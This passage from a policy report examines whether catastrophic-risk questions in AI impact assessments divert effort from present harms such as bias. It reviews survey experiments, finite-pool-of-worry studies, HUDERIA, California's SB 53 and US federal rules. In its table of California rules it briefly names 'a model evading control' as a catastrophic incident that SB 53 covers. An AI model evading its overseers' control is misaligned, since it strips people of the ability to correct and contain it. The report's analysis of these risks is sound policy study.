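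Developers may also have actually shifted effort away from bias. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's cybersecurity risk as low in 2024, and two years later it rated Astra's at its highest level. That increase would justify more cyber testing, and some of the people and computing time for it could have come from work on bias. No published figures show whether they did.

The argument about downstream use, made in the dispute over the EU code, also gives companies a respectable reason to do less about bias at this stage. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, accept that fairness depends on context, but suggest setting out the steps that developers and the organisations using their models should each follow. A short section on bias in a system card would be less worrying if the firms building on the model tested their own products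 than if they and the developer each left the testing to the other.

The explanations predict different things:

| If this is the main cause | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Competition | Less reporting on every topic that doesn't help sales, even at developers that do no catastrophic-risk testing |
| Legal exposure | Bias tests that continue inside companies but go unpublished |
| Politics | A fall among American developers from 2025, with little change elsewhere |
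| Regulation | More detail on the risks a law names, mainly at the developers it covers |
| A shift of effort | Staff and computing time moving from bias to catastrophic risk within the same company |

Reuel and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could score the same 186 reports on catastrophic-risk tests, using the same scale from 0 to 3. If a developer's reporting on bias usually became vaguer when its reporting on weapons became more detailed, displacement would look much more likely. If bias reporting declined just as much at developers that never tested for weapons, something else must be responsible. That comparison would still only cover what companies publish. To find out whether effort moved, somebody would need internal records of staff, budgets and unpublished tests. The EU's AI Office has the power to demand documents, so it has a better chance of getting these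 records than any researcher.

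## Survey experiments on whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

A survey experiment can test whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms such as bias, because the researchers decide at random who reads what. In the largest test so far, people who read about catastrophe became somewhat more worried about it and, on the whole, no less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. That is evidence against one version of the distraction argument. But the experiment measured worry, while the dispute over impact assessments is mostly about time. A developer's staffing records could show whether effort moved away from bias.

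### What participants read and rated

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and let nobody take part twice.

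Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks such as biased decisions, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the answers.

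Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later realised that this question could mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings.

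| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
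| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *P* values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, three or four would probably pass that test by luck.

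The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7% of the scale's range in the first experiment. If they had also distracted people, ratings for immediate risks should have fallen, but six of the seven estimates rose. Only one of those increases remained statistically significant after the adjustment, and it came from the muddled first question.

Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm could mean the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may not go high enough to show the difference, like the impact scale on Canada's form.

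### The result that points towards distraction

One estimate fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted *P* value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold. Relative to its scale, this drop is about as large as the first experiment's increase in the perceived capability to cause immediate harms, so it would be unfair to count the increase as a finding and ignore the drop.

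The third experiment is the best reason to discount the drop of 0.42. It had more participants, and the same measure rose by 0.11. The unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so the true effect in that experiment could have been a small drop, but probably not one of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi call their results on impact mixed and conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems about right. The title of their article is more definite. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

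Another limit is that participants could give every risk a high rating. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank outcomes, which forced them to put one first, and asked whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. These measures are closer to a decision about priorities, but Hoes and Gilardi used the ratings to test for distraction and dropped the rankings and petitions from the third experiment.

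### Readers and assessors

The participants' task differed in important ways from filling in an impact assessment. They read five headlines and answered straight away, without having to examine a system, look for affected groups or meet a deadline. They could become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but an assessor has limited time to divide between the two.

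Survey experiments test individuals, but institutions also have fixed budgets. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the two in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review mainly about the risks of treating AI as if it were human. They take the experiments as evidence that talk of existential risk doesn't distract individuals, but consider it an open question whether such talk affects institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the critics' view.

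*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) offers a reason why an institution might change even if the public doesn't. It applies the idea of "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of what a technology will bring, to accounts of AI risk. It argues that these visions affect which problems officials consider theirs, and so which research they fund and which rules they write. A minister could set up an office for extreme risks because her advisers find the case convincing, while most voters still worry about their jobs. This interpretation of how policy works is plausible, but it needs supporting evidence about budgets and staff.

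When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He too distinguished between individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy, but he thought distraction had occurred in neither. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

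### Worry and attention

The distraction argument resembles the "finite pool of worry", an older idea in psychology that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Weber (2006) credits the idea to Linville and Fischer (1991) and describes a test of it on Argentine farmers. The test came from a project that Hansen, Marx and Weber had reported earlier in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004).

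The farmers faced the same decisions about crops in two scenarios, and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, their costs and the price of the harvest. In the second scenario they also received a forecast of bad growing conditions. Their worry about the weather rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political risk was the same. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the weather, with a correlation of −0.50 in the first scenario and −0.47 in the second. These correlations are weaker evidence than the change between scenarios, because some farmers may have had more to lose from politics and others from drought. Weber also found that farmers' perceptions of the risks were related to the production and pricing decisions they made.

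COVID-19 provided a much larger test, because if worry is finite, a pandemic should have made people less worried about climate change. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the answers didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the effects on "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale.

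Although people were about as worried about climate change as before the pandemic, they tweeted about it much less. The researchers analysed almost 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from an average of 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in data from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Weber, a leading proponent of the finite pool of worry, was one of the researchers and so helped produce some of the best evidence against it. An earlier summary of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and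 colleagues, 2020), used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. At that stage the researchers thought that "worry begets worry", because people who became more worried about COVID-19 also became more worried about climate change.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed, and cites work showing that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts. Attention may also affect worry over time. In CU Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), the psychologist Leaf Van Boven says that directing people's attention to an environmental risk even for a moment can make it more frightening, and that a risk seems less dangerous when they aren't attending to it. People might therefore worry less about a topic that gets little attention for years. Hoes and Gilardi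 couldn't have detected this effect, because their participants answered within minutes of reading.

Two worries about AI should reinforce each other more easily than worries about a virus and the climate. Someone who learns that developers can't reliably control their systems has a new reason to doubt that those systems treat job applicants fairly. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data, reports that people who fear AI could become uncontrollable also tend to be more concerned about misinformation and weak regulation. This doesn't show that one fear causes the other, because a general distrust of technology companies could produce both. But the correlation is more consistent with the small increases in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments than with a finite pool of worry.

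The results on attention are more relevant to impact assessments, and they are less reassuring. An assessor could become more worried about every kind of harm and still write less about discrimination, much as people in the UK stayed worried about climate change while they tweeted about other things.

### Grunewald's figures from 2023

In late 2023 Grunewald tried to measure distraction outside the laboratory by comparing several indicators from before and after the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news. Grunewald disclosed working in AI governance and being closer to the safety camp. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's analysis in their reply to the distraction argument.

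The search data went back to January 2022. Grunewald estimated how interest in other topics changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to −0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5. For most other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald assumed that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, but admitted that this was wrong. A lawsuit or a popular film could easily change both.

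Several well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster after the warnings than before. Funding also continued. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants in 2023 to groups including the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR, and ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. Some of the grants may have preceded the warnings, and foundations can take months to change what they fund.

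Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. The British AI Safety Summit the following month looked less balanced, since three of its four roundtables on risk were on topics related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought an international meeting had good reason to choose problems that no country could solve alone.

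These measures are weak individually, and most of them concern fame or money rather than what anyone did about a biased system. They are also out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the best policy example no longer describes American policy. Britain's AI institute also changed its remit after 2023, when the comparison ended.

More recent data suggest that warnings of extinction never held the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst with every demographic group, and those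 about jobs and children did best. The researchers want to mobilise the public over AI, so they have a reason to find out what works, but they are also arguing for their preferred strategy.

If hardly anyone is thinking about extinction, it can't be distracting many people. But Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy. They found that people rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. Public opinion may therefore do little to stop a government from moving staff from work on bias to work on catastrophic risk, even if most voters would prefer the opposite.

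### When irrelevant answers weaken a judgement

Psychologists also use "dilution" in a narrower sense than loss of effort, for an effect in which people with useful evidence make a less extreme judgement when they are also given irrelevant information. Suppose a reviewer learns that a hiring tool rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men, and rates the risk of discrimination as 9 out of 10. A second reviewer learns the same fact, and also that the tool can't design a pathogen, control a power station or copy itself. If she rates the risk of discrimination as 7, the extra information has diluted her judgement, even though it has no bearing on discrimination.

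This would be like adding catastrophic risk to the single total score on Canada's form, except that it would happen in people's minds. It could happen even if the form had no points, and even if the assessor had done excellent work on discrimination.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley first reported the dilution effect in 1981, in studies where people predicted how somebody would behave. It doesn't always occur. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart ran two experiments and concluded that the added facts matter because they change how typical a person seems of a category. A fact that makes someone seem less typical weakens the prediction, and one that makes them seem more typical can strengthen it. On this account, a page of reassuring answers could make the hiring tool seem less like dangerous software, while a page of worrying ones could make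 the reviewer stricter about everything.

*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* offers another explanation, which is more troubling for official forms. In the experiment, people read favourable or unfavourable information about a product, and the information affected their opinions less when it came with irrelevant details. The proposed reason is partly that people in ordinary conversation assume that what others tell them is relevant. A reviewer might reasonably assume the same of a government form, and give the answers about pathogens some weight because someone chose to ask for them.

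Researchers disagree about whether the dilution effect is a mistake in combining evidence. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reports a test in which people saw simple images and judged how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one answer over another. As its title suggests, the paper disputes the usual view that people combine the evidence badly. None of these studies used impact assessments, so they are a reason to test reviewers for the effect, but they don't show how large it would be.

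The closest evidence on trained assessors comes from medicine. Weber cites 1991 research by Berbaum and colleagues, which found that radiologists often stopped looking after finding one abnormality in an X-ray, and missed others. She connects this with a tendency to take one action against a worrying risk and then stop, even when several would be better. AI assessors might similarly describe one frightening scenario, feel that they have dealt with the risks, and look less hard for others. But they could just as well find a privacy problem first, and then might miss both discrimination and risks from pathogens.

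The order of the questions could matter too. Weber and her colleagues found that people became much more willing to wait for a reward if they listed the reasons for waiting first, because those reasons interfered with the ones they thought of later. Whether order also changes how people judge risks was still an open question when she wrote. If it does, assessment designers could protect attention to present harms by asking about them first, though the later questions about catastrophe might get worse answers.

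### An experiment on assessors

No published experiment appears to have varied the length of an impact assessment, or prompted assessors to list more kinds of harm and then measured what they missed. The safety researchers' proposals still lack a trial comparing forms with and without catastrophic-risk questions. Such a trial would be most useful if researchers randomly assigned trained assessors to one of four versions of the form.

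| Version of the form | Questions added to the ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| Standard | None |
| Capabilities | Ten about tested abilities and who has access |
| Scenarios | Ten asking for descriptions of possible disasters |
| Longer form | Ten equally difficult ones about purchasing and record-keeping |

The last version matters because any ten extra questions might tire people out. If answers about discrimination got worse by the same amount on all three longer forms, the problem would be length, and designers could cut any of the questions. If the answers got worse only with the scenarios, critics of speculative questions would have a strong case.

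The participants should be people who do this work, such as privacy officers and government analysts. Researchers would give each participant a file on a realistic system with ten present harms hidden in it. One might be a table of error rates that leaves out disabled applicants, and another an appeals process that works only online. The main score would be how many of the ten harms the participant finds. Experienced reviewers would grade the proposed remedies for those harms, with the added questions removed so that the reviewers couldn't tell which form the participant had used. Software could record how long participants spend on each section.

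Half of the participants should have a fixed number of hours and the other half as many paid hours as they want. If the added questions reduce attention to present harms only under the fixed limit, an organisation could avoid the problem by paying for more time. Some files should also contain a plausible route to catastrophe, such as a general-purpose model that gives dangerous laboratory advice. The experiment would then also show how often assessors miss such a route when the form has no question about catastrophe, which is the safety advocates' concern.

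The sample would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, a standard approximation is

participants per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose, as an illustration, that assessors with the standard form find six of the ten harms on average, with a standard deviation of two. Detecting a loss of one harm (*d* = 0.5) would take about 64 people per group, and a loss of half a harm (*d* = 0.25) would take about 256. With four versions of the form, that is over 1,000 trained assessors, who would be hard to recruit. Researchers could reduce the number by having each person assess several systems, or begin with two versions.

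Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a loss of attention to present harms would matter. A small study might find no significant difference only because it had too few participants, and advocates of longer forms might cite it anyway. To claim that the questions do no serious damage, the researchers would need a confidence interval that excludes the loss they had decided would matter.

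A second stage could test the dilution effect cheaply. All reviewers would read identical answers about discrimination and rate the risk of it, but half would also receive pages of reassuring answers about catastrophe. Any systematic difference between the two groups' ratings would have to come from the added pages.

Assessors who know that researchers will mark their work may be more careful than a busy official, and a one-day experiment can't measure changes in an agency's hiring over five years. A government could study such long-term effects by introducing catastrophic-risk questions in randomly chosen departments a year or two before the others. In Canada, outsiders could then compare the departments' answers on discrimination in the published assessments.

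## Assessment designs meant to serve both concerns

Until somebody runs such a trial, designers have to rely on arguments, arithmetic and a few older cases. They can cover present harms and catastrophic risks on one form (an integrated assessment), use a short screening form to pick out a few systems for specialists to review (a tiered assessment), or have different bodies assess different risks.

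Any of these designs also has to deal with harms that are ordinary individually but enormous in total. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with software that counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Grading every harm on one scale

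The most detailed integrated form began as a proposal to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) designed it for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*. Its central part is HUDERIA, an impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The form includes a "catastrophic" grade, although some of its designers later worked on the review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that criticised the attention given to speculative risks.

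The team responsible for a system answers about 70 questions on risk factors, then estimates the likelihood of 40 possible harms, such as discrimination, humiliation and loss of life. Each harm gets points for gravity and likelihood.

| Points | Gravity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate or minor | Unlikely |
| 2 | Serious | Possible |
| 3 | Critical | Likely |
| 4 | Catastrophic | Very likely |

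The number of people affected adds from 0.5 points, for up to 10,000 people, to 2 points, for more than a million. The total for each harm is its risk index:

risk index = gravity + people affected + likelihood.

An index of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Leslie and colleagues add the points because the scales are roughly logarithmic, so each step multiplies the harm or its likelihood. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers, so the index is a rough version of the safety advocates' formula, probability times magnitude. But the scales stop at four steps, so an astronomically large harm can't outrank everything else.

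The results for three invented cases show what the formula can capture. The first case uses a gravity of 3, the value for discrimination in the proposal's worked example.

| Case | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased benefits system that will probably harm 50,000 people | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7, high |
| An unlikely disaster that could kill over a million people | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7, high |
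| The same disaster, scored by the reach of a permit tool with few users | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5, moderate |

The form treats both the biased benefits system and the unlikely disaster as serious risks. Its general recommendations depend on the highest risk index, not on a total as in Canada's form, so a low result for one cannot hide a high result for the other. This keeps present harms from being discounted, much as a separate score or an override would.

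The permit tool shows a weakness in the figure for people affected, which comes from a question about how many people the system would affect if the project succeeded. A tool for a few hundred laboratories would score 0.5 even if its model could help someone start a pandemic. The later, fuller assessment includes a question about whether that figure is right for each harm, so a careful team could correct it.

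The proposal also makes it fairly hard to dismiss a disaster as improbable. If a harm rated "unlikely" still has a moderate or high index, the team should confirm the low probability with experts and people who could be affected. The team should choose "not applicable" only if certain that the harm can't occur. But "unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance, so any conceivable disaster that could kill more than a million people scores at least 7. Critics of speculative scenarios could fairly object to that.

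Integration does much less to protect the assessor's effort. The template for the preliminary analysis is more than 130 pages long, although much of it is advice that depends on the answers. In the fuller assessment, the team considers each right in turn, judging how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be repaired. A busy team could easily start copying answers from one right to the next. Affected people can help reassess the harms, which should improve scrutiny, but no outside body can reject a poor assessment.

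### What the Council of Europe adopted

ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, and Data & Society warned in a report that the Council of Europe would need to do a lot of work to develop and test a usable method for HUDERIA, its proposed AI impact assessment. According to the Council's *HUDERIA* page, its Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and a set of supporting questions a year later. Both are voluntary.

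The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) keeps the main ideas of the proposal. Assessors consider how serious a harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether it would be reversible, and how likely it is. But the methodology doesn't prescribe the four grades of gravity or the formula. Authorities or project teams may choose their own way of combining the answers, in numbers or words. This flexibility makes the method easier to adopt, but two teams could assign different levels of risk to the same system.

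The supporting material includes 34 questions about risk factors, some of which fill gaps in Canada's form. Assessors consider how many people the system could affect, with examples ranging from a charity's chatbot to an identity platform used by over 50 million people. They also consider whether someone could repurpose the system, what risks a high level of autonomy could create, and whether several systems doing the same job could cause cumulative harm. Considering cumulative harm could reveal the slow erosion of democracy that worries AlgorithmWatch. The material also lists 17 areas of concern, which include rights such as equality and privacy, as well as children, the environment and democracy.

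The weak point is triage, the step at which a team decides how much more work a system needs. To spare low-risk systems further work, triage lets the team stop if the impacts it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely". Because of the "or", a team could stop just after identifying an impact that is catastrophic but unlikely, which is the kind of risk that safety advocates worry about. The 2021 proposal would have required a check on the low probability. Replacing "or" with "and" would solve much of the problem.

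### A template designed with practitioners

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) at Nokia Bell Labs tried to make a shorter integrated form that people in companies would use. They drew on the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and an international management standard, and revised the template repeatedly with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts.

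In one design, assessors list risks under three headings: the system's technical capabilities, the way people interact with it, and its systemic impacts on society, the economy and the environment. Researchers had found that practitioners struggled to imagine realistic risks when they had to think separately about individuals, groups, organisations and societies. For a benefits system, an assessor could list error rates under capabilities, officials who trust the software too much under interaction, and a national loss of trust in government under systemic impacts. Listing these risks together makes it easier to see that one fault can harm both individuals and the country.

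Assessors then rate the likelihood and level of each risk as high, medium or low. There is no "catastrophic" grade, so a harm that ruins a thousand families and one that kills a million people could both be "high". "Systemic impact" doesn't mean the same as "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act. One compliance expert in the study pointed out that two EU laws use "systemic risk" differently.

To test the template, Bogucka and colleagues completed it for an app that helps people in meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts rated the resulting report and a more conventional one on the same app. They thought the new report gave more complete information and covered the app's impacts more broadly.

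This is useful evidence that practitioners can understand a form with a section on wider effects, but weak evidence about dilution or blindness. The participants judged finished reports and didn't have to find hidden harms, and a meeting app poses few obvious catastrophic risks. All eight practitioners also worked at the company where the researchers developed the template. Bogucka and colleagues acknowledge that teams may understate problems because they are afraid to report them, and a better layout won't fix that.

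### A short screen, then specialists

A tiered assessment mainly helps by letting ordinary assessors concentrate on present harms. Every team still answers the full set of questions about discrimination, privacy and other present harms, but only a few systems need a detailed assessment of catastrophic risk.

Suppose an agency has 200 systems and each question takes ten minutes. Asking fifteen catastrophic-risk questions about every system would take 500 hours. Asking three screening questions would take 100 hours. If four systems then go to specialists who spend 20 hours on each, the total is 180 hours.

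| Design | Staff answering questions | Specialists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen questions for every system | 500 hours | 0 hours | 500 hours |
| Three questions, then four specialist assessments | 100 hours | 80 hours | 180 hours |

The agency saves 320 hours, or 96 minutes for each system. That helps people facing discrimination only if managers let assessors spend the time on present harms. The saving also depends on how many systems the screen sends on. If that number is *n*, then

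total hours = 100 + 20*n*.

The two designs take the same number of hours when *n* is 20, or one system in ten. If half the agency's systems included a general-purpose model and the agency sent all of those to specialists, the total would be 2,100 hours.

A screen that sends too few systems on for assessment is more worrying. Suppose the agency has a fifth dangerous system, but its owner doesn't know what the underlying model can do and answers "no" three times. Assessing it would have taken another 20 hours, for a total of 200. Because the system isn't assessed, the agency saves 320 hours but leaves a dangerous system in use.

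If the fifteen questions would have caught a system that the shorter screen misses, the time saved has to be weighed against the consequences of missing it. Suppose the system has a 16% chance of causing an incident that takes 2,000 hours to clean up. The expected cleanup time is 0.16 × 2,000 = 320 hours, which cancels the time saved. For an incident that kills people, staff hours are the wrong measure, and even a small chance could make the shorter screen a terrible choice. But an owner who doesn't understand the model might also answer the fifteen questions wrongly. The extra questions help only if they lead somebody to get information that the screen would have missed.

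Random checks would be an inefficient way to find the fifth dangerous system. If the agency asked the fifteen questions about 20 randomly chosen systems from the 196 that passed the screen, it would spend another 50 hours and have only about a 10% chance of including that system. Testing the underlying models would probably work better. If the 200 systems use 12 models, specialists could test each model for 20 hours, bringing the total to 340 hours including the screen. The tests would identify the dangerous model whatever the system's owner had answered, though someone would still have to check who could use it and for what. Agencies could reuse the results for every system built on the same model, as they can reuse the American spill study.

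The screen should also treat a "don't know" answer as a reason for more work, as the IEMA primer does. It could also catch present harms on a national scale. Leslie and colleagues recommend an oversight board and a full human rights impact assessment for some projects that could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or longer. In the invented agency, a screening question about scale and duration would take another 33 hours. Without it, a very large benefits system might get the same attention as a small one because neither could help anyone make a weapon.

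### California's separate assessments

Two sets of California rules took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations require businesses to assess risky uses of personal data. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, deals with catastrophic risk from the most advanced models.

| | Privacy regulations | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the main duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
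| What triggers an assessment | Selling personal data, processing sensitive data, or using software to replace human judgement about matters such as jobs, loans or housing | Developing, using or releasing such a model |
| Harms | Loss of privacy and control, discrimination, and economic, physical or psychological harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as help with a weapon or a model evading control |
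| Who can see the results | The agency and the attorney general can demand the full assessment | The public can read the developer's framework and release reports, and the state's emergency office receives summaries on internal use |

This arrangement protects the attention that reviewers and their institutions give to present harms. A privacy official doesn't have to read about pathogens, and the emergency office doesn't have to decide whether a lender treats women fairly, so each body can hire the right experts. It doesn't fully protect the assessor's effort, because a large AI developer may have to comply with both sets of rules and could still give one of them most of its money and staff.

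The bigger problem is the gaps between the two sets of rules. If a bank's software unfairly refused loans to a million people, the privacy regulations would require the bank to consider discrimination, but they have no higher grade for harm on a national scale. SB 53 wouldn't apply, because this isn't the kind of single incident it covers. If a state agency wrongly cut off a million people's benefits, neither would apply, because the privacy regulations cover businesses and SB 53 covers advanced AI developers. A small specialised model that could help design a pathogen might also fall outside SB 53 if its developer had used too little computing power.

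The privacy agency narrowed its regulations before adopting them, after business groups and the governor objected to their cost and scope. This weakened protection against present harms, but the cause seems to have been those objections, not competition from catastrophic-risk questions. As with the EU's split duties, someone who compares only the two final texts could easily mistake one cause for the other.

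A shared referral rule would fill some of the gaps without requiring either body to take over the other's work. For example, if a privacy assessment found that a single fault could seriously harm more than a million people, the company would have to send the assessment to both bodies.

### How two federal categories became one

In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to identify AI that was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". An agency using either kind had to complete an impact assessment, test the system and monitor it. Rights-impacting systems had extra requirements, including assessing and reducing algorithmic discrimination. A system could be in both categories.

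In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the federal categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with one category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must still test these systems, assess their effects, including those on civil rights and privacy, and give people a way to appeal, but the administration dropped the separate requirement on algorithmic discrimination.

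With a single category, officials don't have to argue about whether a biased medical system threatens rights or safety, and affected people can expect the same basic protections either way. But merging the categories also gives officials a chance to drop duties that applied to only one of them. The administration's opposition to diversity policies explains the loss of such duties much better than concern about catastrophe does, especially since the new memo didn't add catastrophic-risk questions.

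Like Canada's form, both versions can miss risks that come from the underlying model's capabilities, because the trigger is mainly what an agency uses the AI for.

### Which designs did better

The cases provide more evidence that assessments miss harms they don't ask about than that catastrophic-risk questions divert effort from present harms. This is partly because a missing question is easy to see, while detecting a shift in effort requires a before-and-after comparison.

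| Case | Evidence of diversion from present harms | Evidence of blindness |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's form | None, since it has no catastrophic-risk questions | No risk questions about misuse of the underlying model for other purposes or loss of control |
| US worst-case rule | Officials reported it but gave no figures | Later assessments left out a very large spill, although the regulations covered unlikely catastrophes |
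| EU rule on major accidents | Some wasted effort, but no clear loss in other chapters | Pipeline reports mentioned accidents without estimating the risk |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Discrimination lost its compulsory place, for disputed reasons | Major accidents were also left off the compulsory list |
| Developers' release reports | Reporting on bias fell, but nobody measured whether catastrophe tests replaced it | Many reports had nothing on bias or privacy |
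| California's two sets of rules | No measurement yet | Gaps for state agencies, smaller models and some national-scale harms |
| US federal categories | A duty on discrimination disappeared, apparently for political reasons | Triggers miss dangerous abilities unrelated to a system's official use |

An evidence threshold gives assessors a stopping point, but the one in the 1986 American rule didn't make the offshore regulator consider a very large spill. Assessors should therefore have to give evidence for excluding a serious risk as well as for including one. The 2021 HUDERIA proposal comes closest to requiring this among the integrated forms.

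Separate scoring has the strongest support, but only as a way to preserve the weight given to present harms, as the arithmetic for Canada's form showed. It doesn't guarantee that an assessor will spend enough time on discrimination or that a reviewer will read the answer.

Letting projects leave a topic out of an assessment works best when someone outside the project can refuse the request, as the Planning Inspectorate did for British airports. The EU code has no such check before a model's release. Banning these exclusions would be worse, because it would produce more needless chapters on topics such as house fires.

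Reusable studies should save effort where many projects share the same hazard. However, nobody seems to have published how many hours the American spill study saved or whether ordinary chapters improved.

The EU code and the American federal rules both lost items on rights, and protecting such items would address that loss. A designer could require every assessment to address discrimination and forbid anyone from using a low catastrophe score to offset the answer. The rule would be more secure in legislation than in guidance, which an administration can replace with a single memo. Legislators can still delay it, as the EU did when it postponed fundamental rights impact assessments.
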